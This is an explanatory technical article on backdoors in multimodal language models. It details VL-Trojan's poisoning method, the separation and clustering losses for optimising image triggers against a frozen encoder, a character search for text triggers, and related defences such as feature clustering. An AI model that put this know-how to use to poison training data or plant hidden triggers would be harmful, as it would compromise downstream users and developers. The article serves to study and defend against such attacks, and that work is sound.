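# Backdoor triggers in multimodal language models: how they are made, why poisoned samples cluster, and how they are found

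## What is a backdoor in a multimodal language model, and how does it get in?

A multimodal language model takes images and text as input and writes text as output. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about documents and charts, and operate software from screenshots. Papers also call them vision-language models (VLMs), LVLMs or MLLMs, with little difference in meaning.

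A backdoor in a multimodal language model is a hidden behaviour that an attacker planted through training. The model works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small image pattern or a short string of text, and then it gives an output that the attacker chose. Ordinary testing rarely reveals the backdoor, because a backdoored captioner still gives normal captions for normal photographs. In *VL-Trojan*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor with only 116 altered training examples, without otherwise interfering with the training process.

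### From image to answer

Most of these models have three parts. *Under the Skin* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a photograph of two cats and the question "What are those?" First, the vision encoder cuts the photograph into small squares and turns each square into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes what the square shows. The encoder is often a version of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions to give an image and its caption similar vectors. *OnceSelect* (2026), a study of how to choose training data, uses a CLIP encoder that divides images 336 pixels wide into squares 14 pixels wide. That makes 24 × 24 = 576 squares, each with a vector of 1,024 numbers.

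The language model cannot use these vectors directly. It works on tokens (words or pieces of words), and in the *OnceSelect* set-up each token has a vector of 4,096 numbers. The connector, a small two-layer network, converts every image vector to that format. The image vectors and the vectors of the question then form one sequence, which the language model continues token by token to produce the answer "two cats". Wang and colleagues note that the language model treats both kinds of vector alike from then on.

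Connectors vary. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe simple projectors like the one above, query-based connectors that compress the image features into fewer vectors, and cross-attention layers, which sit inside the language model and draw on the image features while it writes. OpenFlamingo, the open-source model that Liang and colleagues attacked, has cross-attention layers. In every case the probability of an answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$, given an image $I$ and an instruction $x$, is a product over its tokens:

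$$p(y \mid x, I) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p\big(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1},\, x,\, P(E(I))\big)$$

where $E$ stands for the vision encoder and $P$ for the connector.

### Which parts training changes

Developers usually start from an existing encoder and an existing language model and train the connector to fit them together. Instruction tuning comes next: further training on triplets of an image, an instruction and a response, so that the model answers requests the way people want. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced this for images with a model named LLaVA. For each triplet the training program computes the loss

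$$\ell(I, x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x, I)$$

which is small when the model already gives the response a high probability. The program then shifts the model's weights a little to make the loss smaller.

Training need not change every part of the model. A part whose weights stay fixed is "frozen", and developers differ over which parts to freeze. According to Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026) in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, instruction tuning usually updates every part. They wrongly include LLaVA as an example; Liu and colleagues state that they always kept its encoder frozen. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark that compares backdoor attacks, also freezes the encoder in its main experiments and describes this as common practice. *Read Before You Use* (2026), on how models use visual information, freezes both the encoder and the connector. Large developers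 have the resources to train every part. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team trains the connector alone on about 67 billion tokens, then all three parts together on more than two trillion.

| Training run | Vision encoder | Connector | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo, in Liang and colleagues | frozen | trained | frozen |
| LLaVA, first stage, in Liu and colleagues | frozen | trained | frozen |
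| LLaVA, instruction tuning | frozen | trained | trained |
| *BackdoorVLM*, main experiments | frozen | trained | trained |
| *OnceSelect* | frozen | trained | small added matrices only (LoRA) |
| *Read Before You Use* | frozen | frozen | small added matrices only (LoRA) |
| *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, after the first stage | trained | trained | trained |

People who adapt an existing model on a modest budget typically freeze the encoder. They are also the most likely to tune the model on data that somebody else made.

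### How a few altered samples install the rule

Suppose a company tunes a captioner on about 23,000 triplets of image, instruction and caption, including 116 that an attacker has poisoned. The attacker took ordinary triplets, such as a street scene with an instruction to describe it and a correct caption. They added a trigger to the image, the instruction or both, and replaced the caption with a target response. Liang and colleagues used the harmless response "The image depicts a photo of a banana." After tuning, the captioner still describes a street scene correctly, but gives the banana response when the trigger is added.

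The share of poisoned samples in the data is the poisoning rate, $\rho$, which is 0.5% in this case. The company's training program minimises the average loss over everything in the file. That average splits into two terms:

$$L = (1-\rho)\; \underset{\text{clean}}{\text{mean}}\; \ell(I, x, y) \;+\; \rho\; \underset{\text{poisoned}}{\text{mean}}\; \ell(\hat I, \hat x, \hat y)$$

where the hats mark the triggered image, the triggered instruction and the target response. A captioner that ignores the trigger does well on the first term and badly on the second. One that writes "banana" every time does the reverse. Only a captioner that responds to the trigger, and otherwise describes the picture, keeps both terms low, and standard training moves the weights towards whatever lowers the total. The company installs the backdoor itself, with its own unmodified software.

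*BackdoorVLM* writes the same objective with a weight λ in front of the poisoned term. If the attacker only supplies data, λ is 1 because each poisoned triplet counts as much as a clean one. An attacker who controls training can raise λ or use a different loss.

Half a percent of the data can have a large effect because the poisoned samples all push the weights towards the same response to the same pattern. The clean samples do little to counteract this, since they don't contain the pattern. This explanation assumes that the trigger noticeably changes the input to the parts of the model being trained. If a frozen encoder turns the street images with and without the trigger into nearly the same vectors, training calls for different answers to nearly the same input, and the model may not learn the backdoor. VL-Trojan's image trigger gets around this problem.

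### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example also makes a model go wrong through a small change to its input, and the two are easy to confuse. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, define the targeted kind as a search for a perturbation $\delta$:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(F(X + \delta;\, \theta),\, Y_{\text{target}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon$$

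An adversarial attack leaves the model $F$ and its weights $\theta$ unchanged. The attacker looks for a small change to the original input $X$, limited by $\epsilon$, that makes the model err in the desired way. In a backdoor attack, the attacker changes $\theta$ through the training data so that the model reacts to a pattern the attacker chose.

Testing the pattern on a model that wasn't trained on the poisoned data usually distinguishes a backdoor trigger from an adversarial example. The trigger has no special effect on such a model, so a captioner shown a street photo containing the trigger describes the street, perhaps with an odd patch in it. An adversarial example may still work because it doesn't depend on poisoning.

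Researchers don't use these terms consistently. Jain and colleagues use "discrete triggers" for adversarial patches that work on many different images, even though nobody tampered with the model's training. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes attacks that act only on a deployed model's inputs. The narrower definition used for VL-Trojan counts an attack as a backdoor only if someone tampered with the model's training.

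### What the attacker controls and knows

Attackers differ in what they can change. A data-level attacker only adds or alters training samples, while a training-level attacker runs some or all of the tuning and releases the result. *BackdoorVLM* classifies VL-Trojan as a data-level attack, and TrojVLM and VLOOD, which use specially designed losses, as training-level attacks. Control over one component can also be enough. Wang, Bai and colleagues consider an attacker who publishes a poisoned connector for a well-known pair of encoder and language model. A victim who uses this connector ends up with a backdoored system even if they download the encoder and language model from their official sources. In LLaVA-1.5, the connector has only about 21 million parameters, far below 1% of the language model's count, so customising one takes modest effort.

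Liang and colleagues test two levels of attacker knowledge. With limited access, the attacker knows the architecture and weights of the victim model's vision encoder but nothing about its other parts. This is fairly realistic because many models share a handful of public encoders. All the released OpenFlamingo models use the same CLIP encoder, and the original LLaVA uses one of the same type. With black-box access, the attacker doesn't know the architecture or weights of any part, and has to design the trigger on a public surrogate encoder, which may not resemble the victim's.

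Other papers use these terms differently. Jain and colleagues allow a black-box attacker to query the model and learn from its replies. Zhou and colleagues classify most backdoor attacks as "white-box" because the attacker has access to training data, yet their own table labels several data-poisoning attacks "gray-box". The label alone is therefore not a reliable guide to what an attacker could see and change.

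### Why the data is open to tampering

Good triplets take a lot of work to make. Liang and colleagues observe that people therefore use outside datasets or have a commercial model generate the triplets. For LLaVA, Liu and colleagues produced 158,000 triplets by giving captions and object positions to a text-only version of GPT-4. The only annotations people wrote for this were a few seed examples. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with that dataset. But when models write the responses and others download them in bulk, few people read individual samples, so 116 strange ones can go unnoticed.

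Zhou and colleagues describe how backdoors usually get into text models. Practitioners download a public dataset and an open model, then fine-tune the model on the dataset. An attacker can upload a poisoned version of either.

A backdoor can also get in through a fine-tuning service. The customer uploads a file of triplets, and the service runs a standard training job and returns or hosts the tuned model. If the file contains poisoned samples, the job installs the backdoor even if neither the customer nor the operator does anything wrong. The customer also depends on the honesty of the operator, who has all the powers of a training-level attacker.

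### What an attacker can aim for

*BackdoorVLM* sorts backdoor targets into five types. In targeted refusal, the trigger makes the model refuse any request with a fixed sentence. In malicious injection, the model answers correctly and then adds the attacker's text, such as an advertisement. A jailbreak backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Concept substitution replaces one concept with another in an otherwise fluent answer, as when a model calls every dog a cat. In perceptual hijack, the model responds as if it had received a different image, chosen by the attacker.

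The benchmark lists VL-Trojan under concept substitution. The banana captioner is a borderline case, however, because describing any street or beach as a banana looks much like hijacked perception. The types also differ in how quickly a user would notice them. Users are likely to complain if a model suddenly refuses everything, but they may not notice for a long time that it adds one extra sentence to the end of a correct answer.

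Jain and colleagues describe "shadow-activated" backdoors, which take effect whenever the conversation turns to a certain object or concept, so the attacker doesn't need to add a trigger to the input.

### How researchers measure attacks and defences

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that yield the attacker's output. Liang and colleagues count an attack as successful when the caption wrongly contains the word "banana". A high ASR is of little use to an attacker if the model has become noticeably worse, so papers also report quality on clean inputs. Captions are usually scored with CIDEr, which measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with human-written captions for the same image, giving rarer sequences more weight. On COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, OpenFlamingo scored 87.17 after clean tuning and 87.19 after tuning on VL-Trojan's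 poisoned data, too small a difference to reveal the backdoor, even though its ASR was 99.82%.

Both measures need a baseline. In *BackdoorVLM*'s jailbreak tests, the original LLaVA-1.5 had an "attack success rate" of 35.6% with no trigger and no poisoning, because it already complied with that many harmful requests. After poisoning with a simple image patch, the rate was 32.3% with the trigger and 26.1% without it, so the backdoor contributed very little. CIDEr can exaggerate a poisoned model's captioning ability. On COCO, the original Qwen2.5-VL scored 37.6 and the poisoned versions about 137. *BackdoorVLM* warns that the score can change sharply with answer format and style, and tuning on COCO captions changes both, so the poisoned versions should be compared with a model tuned the same way on clean data.

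To say how close two feature vectors $u$ and $v$ lie, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed.

For a filter that searches a dataset for poison, recall is the share of poisoned samples it removes, and the false positive rate is the share of clean samples it removes by mistake. If the company's 23,200 triplets include 116 poisoned ones, a filter with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% would remove about 104 poisoned samples and leave 12. It would also remove about 1,150 clean samples, so more than nine in ten of its removals would be mistakes.

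### Where VL-Trojan comes from

Liang and colleagues trace backdoor research to BadNets in 2017, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg attacked image-recognition models using a small patch as the trigger. (The rare text tokens that Zhou and colleagues attribute to BadNets came from later adaptations to language. *BackdoorVLM* cites the 2017 paper for its image patch and a more recent one for its text version.) In 2021 Carlini and Terzis poisoned contrastive models, the family that includes CLIP. In 2022 TrojVQA introduced a dual-key backdoor for systems that answer questions about images, combining a trigger in the picture with another in the question. VL-Trojan then applied backdoors to the instruction tuning of models that write free text, and a journal version appeared in 2025.

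VL-Trojan also draws on an observation from Bansal and colleagues' 2023 work on contrastive models that, when the encoder is trainable, the features of poisoned images move away from those of clean images and form a cluster. Liang and colleagues designed their trigger to produce this pattern in a frozen encoder, a strategy they call "isolating and clustering". Defenders use clustering to look for poisoned samples. They group the samples of a suspect dataset by their features, in the hope that the poisoned ones will form a separate group. Activation clustering, one of the defences in Zhou and colleagues' survey, works this way. An attacker who packs the poisoned features tightly together makes the backdoor easier to learn, but may also make the poisoned samples easier to find.

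## How can an image trigger work when the vision encoder is frozen?

A small patch often barely changes the features that a frozen vision encoder produces. Training can't change the encoder, and the rest of the model receives only its features. An attacker who wants a reliable image trigger therefore has to find a pattern that already changes those features substantially. VL-Trojan searches for such a pattern before instruction tuning begins.

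### Two answers for nearly the same input

In OpenFlamingo, training changes only the connector, which consists of a resampler and cross-attention layers. The resampler condenses the image features into fewer vectors, which the cross-attention layers take as input.

Take a street photograph $I$ with a correct caption $y$, and a copy $\hat I$ that carries the trigger and has the target response $\hat y$. Tuning tries to make two probabilities high at once:

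$$p\big(y \mid x, P(E(I))\big) \quad \text{and} \quad p\big(\hat y \mid x, P(E(\hat I))\big)$$

Here $E$ is the frozen encoder, and only the connector $P$ can change. If $E(\hat I)$ is nearly equal to $E(I)$, the connector receives nearly the same input for both images, but the model should produce a street caption for one and a banana caption for the other. Liang and colleagues attribute the poor results of ordinary image triggers on OpenFlamingo to this conflict.

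It helps to work out the extreme case, in which the trigger leaves the features completely unchanged. Count every correct description as a single answer, "describe the picture". The model then has to give the banana response the same probability $q$ whether or not the trigger is there. With a poisoning rate of $\rho$, the average loss is

$$L(q) = -(1-\rho)\log(1-q) - \rho \log q$$

which is smallest at $q = \rho$. If 0.5% of the samples are poisoned, training leaves every picture with a 0.5% probability of the banana response. A model that always writes its most likely answer will describe the picture every time, and the ASR is zero. Training could lower the loss further by memorising the poisoned photographs one by one, but this wouldn't help an attacker who wants the trigger to work on new photographs.

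### Older triggers on OpenFlamingo

Liang and colleagues tested five triggers from earlier research on image classifiers. BadNets puts a small patch on the image, and Blended mixes a faint second picture into all of it. ISSBA hides data inside the image, a technique called steganography. FTrojan changes the image's frequency components, and SIG adds a wave pattern. For each attack, they poisoned 116 samples, or 0.5% of an image-description dataset, and tuned OpenFlamingo on it. They then tested the model on COCO and Flickr-30K, two collections of captioned photographs.

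| Attack | ASR on COCO | ASR on Flickr-30K | Clean caption score on COCO (CIDEr) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 87.17 |
| BadNets | 37.30% | 52.80% | 87.97 |
| Blended | 30.72% | 24.50% | 88.45 |
| ISSBA | 10.36% | 12.10% | 89.89 |
| FTrojan | 0.78% | 0.10% | 89.83 |
| SIG | 0.88% | 0.20% | 86.05 |
| VL-Trojan | 99.82% | 99.90% | 87.19 |

All the tuned models captioned clean photographs about equally well, so faulty training doesn't explain the weak attacks. With FTrojan and SIG, the model still described the picture, much as in the extreme case above. The BadNets patch succeeded between a third and a half of the time, so the encoder must pass on some trace of the patch, but not enough for a reliable backdoor.

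The attacks in the table aren't fully comparable. VL-Trojan's row combines the image trigger with a text trigger in the instruction, while the older attacks alter only the image. This makes little difference here, because VL-Trojan's image trigger reached 99.94% on COCO by itself. The attackers' knowledge of the model matters more. The older attacks use generic patterns, such as the BadNets patch, which anyone can apply without knowing the target model, whereas Liang and colleagues optimised their trigger on the same encoder that OpenFlamingo uses.

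The size of VL-Trojan's advantage is also less certain than the table suggests. The 2024 preprint reports a lead of 62.52 percentage points over BadNets on COCO. In the 2025 journal version, Liang and colleagues still name the frozen encoder as the obstacle and "active reshaping of poisoned features" as their remedy, but they report a gain of only 15.68 points over the baselines. If VL-Trojan's ASR stayed close to 100%, the competing attacks in that comparison must have reached about 84%. Some image triggers not tailored to the encoder probably do much better than the preprint's table implies.

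### Poisoned features when the encoder can learn

The idea for VL-Trojan's trigger came from models whose encoder is not frozen. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) trained CLIP models from scratch on three million image-caption pairs, after adding a trigger to 1,500 of the images and replacing their captions with ones about bananas.

The 1,500 poisoned images showed different things, but their captions were all about bananas. Since CLIP learns to match images to their captions, training moved the embeddings of these images towards the same region. An encoder can do this by responding strongly to the trigger and ignoring the rest of the picture.

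To check whether this had happened, Bansal and colleagues took 500 ordinary photographs, added the Blended trigger to a copy of each, and measured the average distance between original and copy as

$$d = 2 - 2\cos\big(E(I), E(\hat I)\big)$$

This is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 2 for perpendicular ones and 4 for opposite ones. The value of $d$ was 0.4 in a CLIP model trained on clean data and 1.62 in the poisoned model. These distances correspond to average cosine similarities of 0.80 and 0.19, or angles of roughly 37 and 79 degrees. When Bansal and colleagues plotted the poisoned model's vectors on a two-dimensional map, the triggered copies formed a separate cluster far from the originals. The model labelled about 99% of triggered photographs as bananas.

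The distances are more reliable evidence than these maps, which can exaggerate the gaps between groups. The distances also shrank when Bansal and colleagues removed the backdoor. Their method, which tunes the poisoned model on clean pairs with an extra training objective, reduced $d$ to 0.57 and the Blended trigger's ASR from 99.45% to 9.8%. Ordinary supervised tuning on labelled photographs left $d$ higher, at 0.71, but reduced the ASR to 0%. The separation is clearly associated with the backdoor, but the distance alone doesn't determine how often the attack succeeds.

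A frozen encoder can't learn this arrangement from poisoned data, so Liang and colleagues adjust the trigger instead.

### Why the angle matters

A two-dimensional example shows what the attacker gains by optimising the trigger. Suppose the encoder represents each image as an arrow of length 1 in a plane, and a clean street photograph gives the arrow $u = (1, 0)$. An ordinary trigger turns the arrow by 10 degrees, to $(0.98, 0.17)$. An optimised trigger turns it by 120 degrees, to $(-0.50, 0.87)$. The tips of two arrows separated by an angle $\theta$ are $2\sin(\theta/2)$ apart, so the ordinary trigger moves the tip by 0.17 and the optimised one moves it by 1.73.

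Now let the rest of the model decide between street and banana with a linear readout, the simplest rule available. It computes a score

$$s(v) = w \cdot v + b$$

for the arrow $v$, and a higher score makes the banana response more likely. Suppose the triggered photograph has to score one point more than the clean one. Then $w \cdot (v - u) = 1$, and the shortest $w$ that satisfies this has length $1/\lVert v-u \rVert$. That comes to 5.7 at 10 degrees and 0.58 at 120 degrees. The readout needs about ten times the weight to tell the first pair apart by the same margin.

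Such a large weight also affects clean photographs, because they differ from one another too. Suppose a second clean photograph lies 0.17 from the first, in the same direction as the ordinary trigger. The large weight gives this photograph a full point too, and the model may call it a banana. An equally large difference in the direction of the optimised trigger would add only 0.1 points with the small weight. Since false alarms raise the loss on clean samples, training on those samples pushes the large weight down and hardly affects the small one.

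The angle also affects how fast the model learns. Imagine that every training step pushes the triggered photograph's score up and the clean one's down with equal force. The weight $w$ then moves by $\eta(v-u)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and the gap between the scores grows by

$$\eta \lVert v - u \rVert^2 = \eta\,(2 - 2\cos\theta)$$

The expression in brackets is the distance that Bansal and colleagues measured. It is 0.03 at 10 degrees and 3 at 120 degrees, so the ordinary trigger needs about a hundred times as many steps to produce the same gap. For the distances in their two CLIP models, 0.4 and 1.62, it would need only about four times as many.

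The example shows the direction of the effect but not its size. Real connectors are far more complicated than a linear readout, and a network with several layers can amplify small differences. Clean samples also vastly outnumber poisoned ones, so the two pushes aren't equal. The 10-degree figure is also an assumption. The Blended trigger moved the features of Bansal and colleagues' clean model by about 37 degrees, which may help explain why some whole-image triggers succeed despite a frozen encoder.

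### The two losses behind the image trigger

An attacker with limited access can run images through a copy of the victim's encoder and compute how a change to the trigger's pixels would change the features. Liang and colleagues use this to train a small network that produces the trigger. The encoder stays fixed throughout, and training uses only the images the attacker intends to poison, so it takes little computation.

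Two losses guide the search. The separation loss moves triggered images away from clean content:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\cos\big(E(\hat I_i), E(I_i)\big) + \cos\big(E(\hat I_i), T(y_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of images in a batch, $y_i$ is the correct text for image $I_i$, and $T$ is CLIP's text encoder. The first cosine measures the similarity between a triggered image and its original. The second measures the similarity between the triggered image and the vector of the correct text, which is possible because CLIP places images and captions in a shared space. Lowering the loss reduces both similarities.

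If the trigger only moved a street photograph's features away from those of the original, they could still end up among the features of other street photographs. The vector of a street caption represents the content more generally, so moving the features away from it as well makes this less likely. Liang and colleagues describe the aim as semantic separation.

The clustering loss brings the triggered images together:

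$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\cos\big(E(\hat I_i), E(\hat I_{i+1})\big)$$

Because of the minus sign, lowering this loss raises the similarity between each triggered image and the next one in the batch. The program shuffles the images, so each one gets different neighbours over time and the whole set becomes more similar. This takes $N-1$ comparisons per batch, while comparing every pair would take $N(N-1)/2$.

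The full objective is a weighted sum, $\alpha\mathcal{L}_1 + \beta\mathcal{L}_2$, in which $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between separation and clustering.

Neither loss contains the target response. The search produces a trigger that moves the encoder's features a long way, but the trigger has no connection with bananas until the victim tunes the model on the poisoned triplets. An OpenFlamingo model tuned only on clean data might well describe an image with this trigger badly because of the change in features, but nothing in particular would lead it to mention a banana.

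Clustering makes the poisoned samples reinforce one another. In the linear readout, the combined push from $n$ poisoned samples is proportional to the average of their feature vectors. If the vectors have length 1 and their average pairwise cosine similarity is $\bar c$, the length of that average follows from

$$\Big\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \Big\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big)\bar c$$

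If 58 poisoned samples have an average similarity of 0.2, their mean vector has length 0.46. At an average similarity of 0.9 the length is 0.95, so the same number of samples pushes the model about twice as hard in one direction. A tight cluster also helps the attack after training, because a new photograph with the trigger is likely to land close to the poisoned samples that the model has learned to answer with the target response.

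### Separation does most of the work

Liang and colleagues tested the losses separately on the smallest OpenFlamingo model, with three billion parameters. They halved the poisoning rate to 0.25%, or about 58 samples, and used only an image trigger in the runs below.

| Image trigger | ASR on COCO | ASR on Flickr-30K |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.66% | 0.10% |
| Clustering loss only | 16.64% | 21.10% |
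| Separation loss only | 88.96% | 89.30% |
| Both losses | 96.68% | 98.30% |

The BadNets patch succeeded 37.30% of the time on COCO with 116 samples, but was almost useless with half as many. A trigger optimised only to separate triggered features from clean ones succeeded nearly 90% of the time. Both used the same encoder, connector and training procedure, so this is the best evidence that the BadNets patch did poorly because its triggered features were too similar to clean ones.

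Clustering alone gave poor results because $\mathcal{L}_2$ contains no clean images. In the two-dimensional example, suppose clean photographs point anywhere between −20 and +20 degrees, and the trigger moves every poisoned photograph to exactly 0 degrees. The clustering loss is then as low as it can be, but some clean photographs also point to 0 degrees. No readout can give different answers to identical features, so the original conflict remains. Liang and colleagues also attribute their result to heavy overlap between the clustered features and the clean ones.

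Even so, 16.64% is well above the patch's 0.66%. The cluster may have ended up partly outside the clean region, or the poisoned samples may have reinforced one another enough to overcome some of the overlap.

The separation loss $\mathcal{L}_1$ also has a weakness, since it doesn't require all triggered images to move in the same direction. If half of them turned by +120 degrees and the other half by −120 degrees, each would be far from its original, but the average of their vectors would be only 0.5 long. In practice, a single pattern applied to every image probably moves most of them in similar directions, so they cluster somewhat even though $\mathcal{L}_1$ doesn't require it. This would explain why the separation loss works so well on its own.

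Adding the clustering loss to the separation loss raised the attack success rate on COCO by 7.7 points, reducing the share of failed attacks from 11.0% to 3.3%. Liang and colleagues conclude that the two objectives promote each other, but their figures support only the weaker claim that clustering helps once the features are separate. Liang and colleagues report one figure for each condition, with no repeated runs, so the gain from clustering is less certain than the much larger gain from separation, though the results on Flickr-30K follow the same pattern.

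### How much of an obstacle is a frozen encoder?

Later experiments on other models only partly support this account. *BackdoorVLM* reports tests of LLaVA-1.5 with a frozen encoder and a trainable connector and language model. The target output was a fixed refusal. With about 1% of the samples poisoned, the Blended trigger had an ASR of 97.3%, while a small patch and the SIG wave pattern both had an ASR of 0.0%. With about 5% poisoned, the patch reached 99.0% and the wave pattern 98.8%.

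More poisoned data can therefore make up for a trigger that barely changes the features. So can more training. In a further test at 1%, the patch's ASR rose quickly when training continued for several more passes over the same data. Both results fit the readout example, in which a small angle makes the backdoor slow to learn but not impossible. An attacker who can insert only a few samples, and has no say in how long the victim trains, gains the most from an optimised trigger. (VL-Trojan still worked with 23 samples.)

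The 1% results don't show how much of the difficulty came from freezing the encoder, because they include no matching run with a trainable one. At 5% there is such a comparison. When every part of LLaVA-1.5 was trainable, the patch's ASR was higher for all five types of target than when the encoder was frozen, but the difference varied widely:

| Target, with a patch trigger at 5% | Encoder frozen | Every part trained |
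|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Malicious injection | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Jailbreak | 97.1% | 99.7% |
| Concept substitution | 64.8% | 77.1% |
| Perceptual hijack | 59.5% | 98.4% |

To give a fixed refusal, the model only has to detect the trigger. In the perceptual hijack, it has to answer as though it had received a different picture, and training the encoder may help with that. Small differences in this table mean little, because another set of runs with a patch, a frozen encoder and about 5% poisoning gave 65.4% for perceptual hijack and 71.7% for concept substitution, six or seven points more than the figures above.

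LLaVA-1.5's language model was trainable in all these runs, so many more weights could be adjusted to amplify a faint signal. *ProjLens* (2026), a study of how backdoors work inside the connector, is closer to OpenFlamingo's situation. It also uses LLaVA-1.5 but trains only the connector, with a poisoning rate of 10%. Four backdoors with different triggers and targets succeeded, with ASRs between 82.00% and 98.30%. Two others failed: a small patch meant to cause refusals reached 1.50%, and a local patch of noise reached 7.65%.

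A small patch failed here even with 10% poisoning, although 5% was enough in *BackdoorVLM*. The trainable language model there may explain the difference, but the patches also differed. In the connector-only experiments, a coloured patch had a 98.30% success rate with a different target, malicious injection, so a small trigger can work when the encoder is frozen.

The researchers then tested whether triggered images could be told apart from clean ones after the connector. They averaged the connector's output vectors for each image and trained a small classifier on these averages. Its F1 score, which is high only if the classifier finds most triggered images and raises few false alarms, was between 71.00% and 98.16% for the successful backdoors. For the failed ones, it was 19.39% and 56.12%. *ProjLens* concludes that a backdoor can succeed only if its trigger features are separable.

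That conclusion agrees with VL-Trojan's ablation but goes further than the experiment allows. The classifier used the output of connectors already trained on poisoned data. Successful training may itself have made the trigger features separable, so poor separation could be a result of a failed attack rather than its cause. Better separation also didn't always mean a higher ASR among the successful attacks. The jailbreak backdoor had the highest F1 score and the lowest ASR, while the perceptual hijack had an F1 score of 71.00% and an ASR of 97.00%. VL-Trojan's ablation is stronger evidence because the attackers changed the separation themselves, before tuning, and the ASR changed with it.

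### Direction and length

VL-Trojan's losses use cosine similarity, which depends on the vectors' directions but not their lengths. The connector receives the full vectors, so a trigger could work by changing either.

*ProjLens* suggests that length plays a large part. The researchers compared the connector's output for the same image before and after poisoned tuning. They found that tuning had shifted the outputs for clean and triggered images in almost the same direction. With $v$ for the encoder's vector for one square of the image, the finding is roughly

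$$P_{\text{after}}(v) - P_{\text{before}}(v) \approx c\,\lVert v \rVert\, r$$

where $r$ is the shared direction and $c$ a constant. In the refusal backdoor, $r$ pointed towards pieces of text such as "I" and "m", the beginning of "I'm sorry". The size of the shift rose almost in step with the length of $v$, with a correlation above 0.95. On this account, a trigger changes the lengths of some image vectors, the connector then shifts those vectors by a different amount, and this tips the language model into the target response.

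The shared direction would also explain a side effect on clean images. After tuning, a normalised measure of the refusal sentence's probability rose from 13.30% to 50.87% on images with no trigger, although the model never refused them. The connector had apparently moved clean images towards the target response, but not far enough to change the output. This would be expected if clean and triggered images remain hard to tell apart.

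The correlation with length is limited evidence that length activates the backdoor. Doubling an input vector doubles the output of any linear map, so it also doubles the difference between the outputs of two linear maps. The connector in LLaVA-1.5 isn't linear, but it has only two layers and may behave similarly. Establishing that length activates the backdoor would require changing the lengths of the image vectors without changing their directions and checking whether the target response appears.

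If length does matter, the 10-degree example is incomplete, because two triggers could turn the features by the same small angle while only one also made them much longer or shorter. The connector would learn that one more easily. Cosine similarity would not distinguish the two triggers, whether an attacker used it to design a trigger or a defender used it to search for poisoned samples.

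## How does the character-by-character search for a text trigger work?

VL-Trojan also uses a text trigger, a short string of characters that the attacker adds to the instruction. Like the image trigger, it should set the features of poisoned samples apart from those of clean ones. Liang and colleagues found the image pattern by adjusting pixel values in small steps. Letters don't allow such small changes, so the program has to try out characters and compare the results.

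### Why letters can't be adjusted like pixels

A pixel's brightness is a number. For each pixel, the gradient gives how much a tiny increase in brightness would change the loss. The program adjusts every pixel's brightness slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

Each character in a text trigger is chosen from a list. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025), a study of how small changes in spelling affect CLIP, represents each character as a row of zeros with a single 1. With an alphabet of three letters, a is (1, 0, 0) and b is (0, 1, 0). A gradient step might turn a into (0.97, 0.03, 0), which isn't a character, and rounding it to the nearest character gives a again. Changing a to b takes a large jump, but a gradient is only reliable for small steps.

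Text encoders also process text as tokens, and one extra character can change how the text is split into them. The resulting vector may change a lot or hardly at all. In tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, an attacker who could change a single character in each news text reduced a CLIP model's accuracy at sorting the texts by topic to 44.5%.

People are bad at guessing which characters will have a large effect. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, added five-character strings to prompts for an image generator that uses CLIP's text encoder. One string led the generator to draw robots when the prompt asked for a bicycle against a brick wall, and lowered the score for how well the pictures matched the prompt from 0.293 to 0.217. They wondered whether the string had combined with the word "wall" to form the title of a robot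 film. But when they instead added the letter needed to complete the title, or the title itself, the scores were between 0.285 and 0.297, about the same as with nothing added.

### What the string has to achieve

Let $x_i$ be a clean instruction, $x_i \oplus s$ the same instruction with the string $s$ added, and $T$ a text encoder. The search looks for the string with the lowest average cosine similarity:

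$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(T(x_i \oplus s),\, T(x_i)\big)$$

The score is an average over $N$ instructions because one string has to work for all of them. A string that greatly changes the vector for "Describe this picture" but barely changes the one for "What is happening here?" will get a mediocre score.

This is the text version of the separation loss for images. It has no clustering term and, like the image losses, doesn't use the target response. It also doesn't favour readable strings. The only limit on the string is its maximum length in characters.

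To compute the score, the attacker submits a text to the encoder, receives a vector and calculates a cosine similarity. They don't need to see the encoder's weights or compute a gradient. Liang and colleagues call this "black-box access to the text encoder", though "black-box" can also mean that the attacker knows nothing about the victim model.

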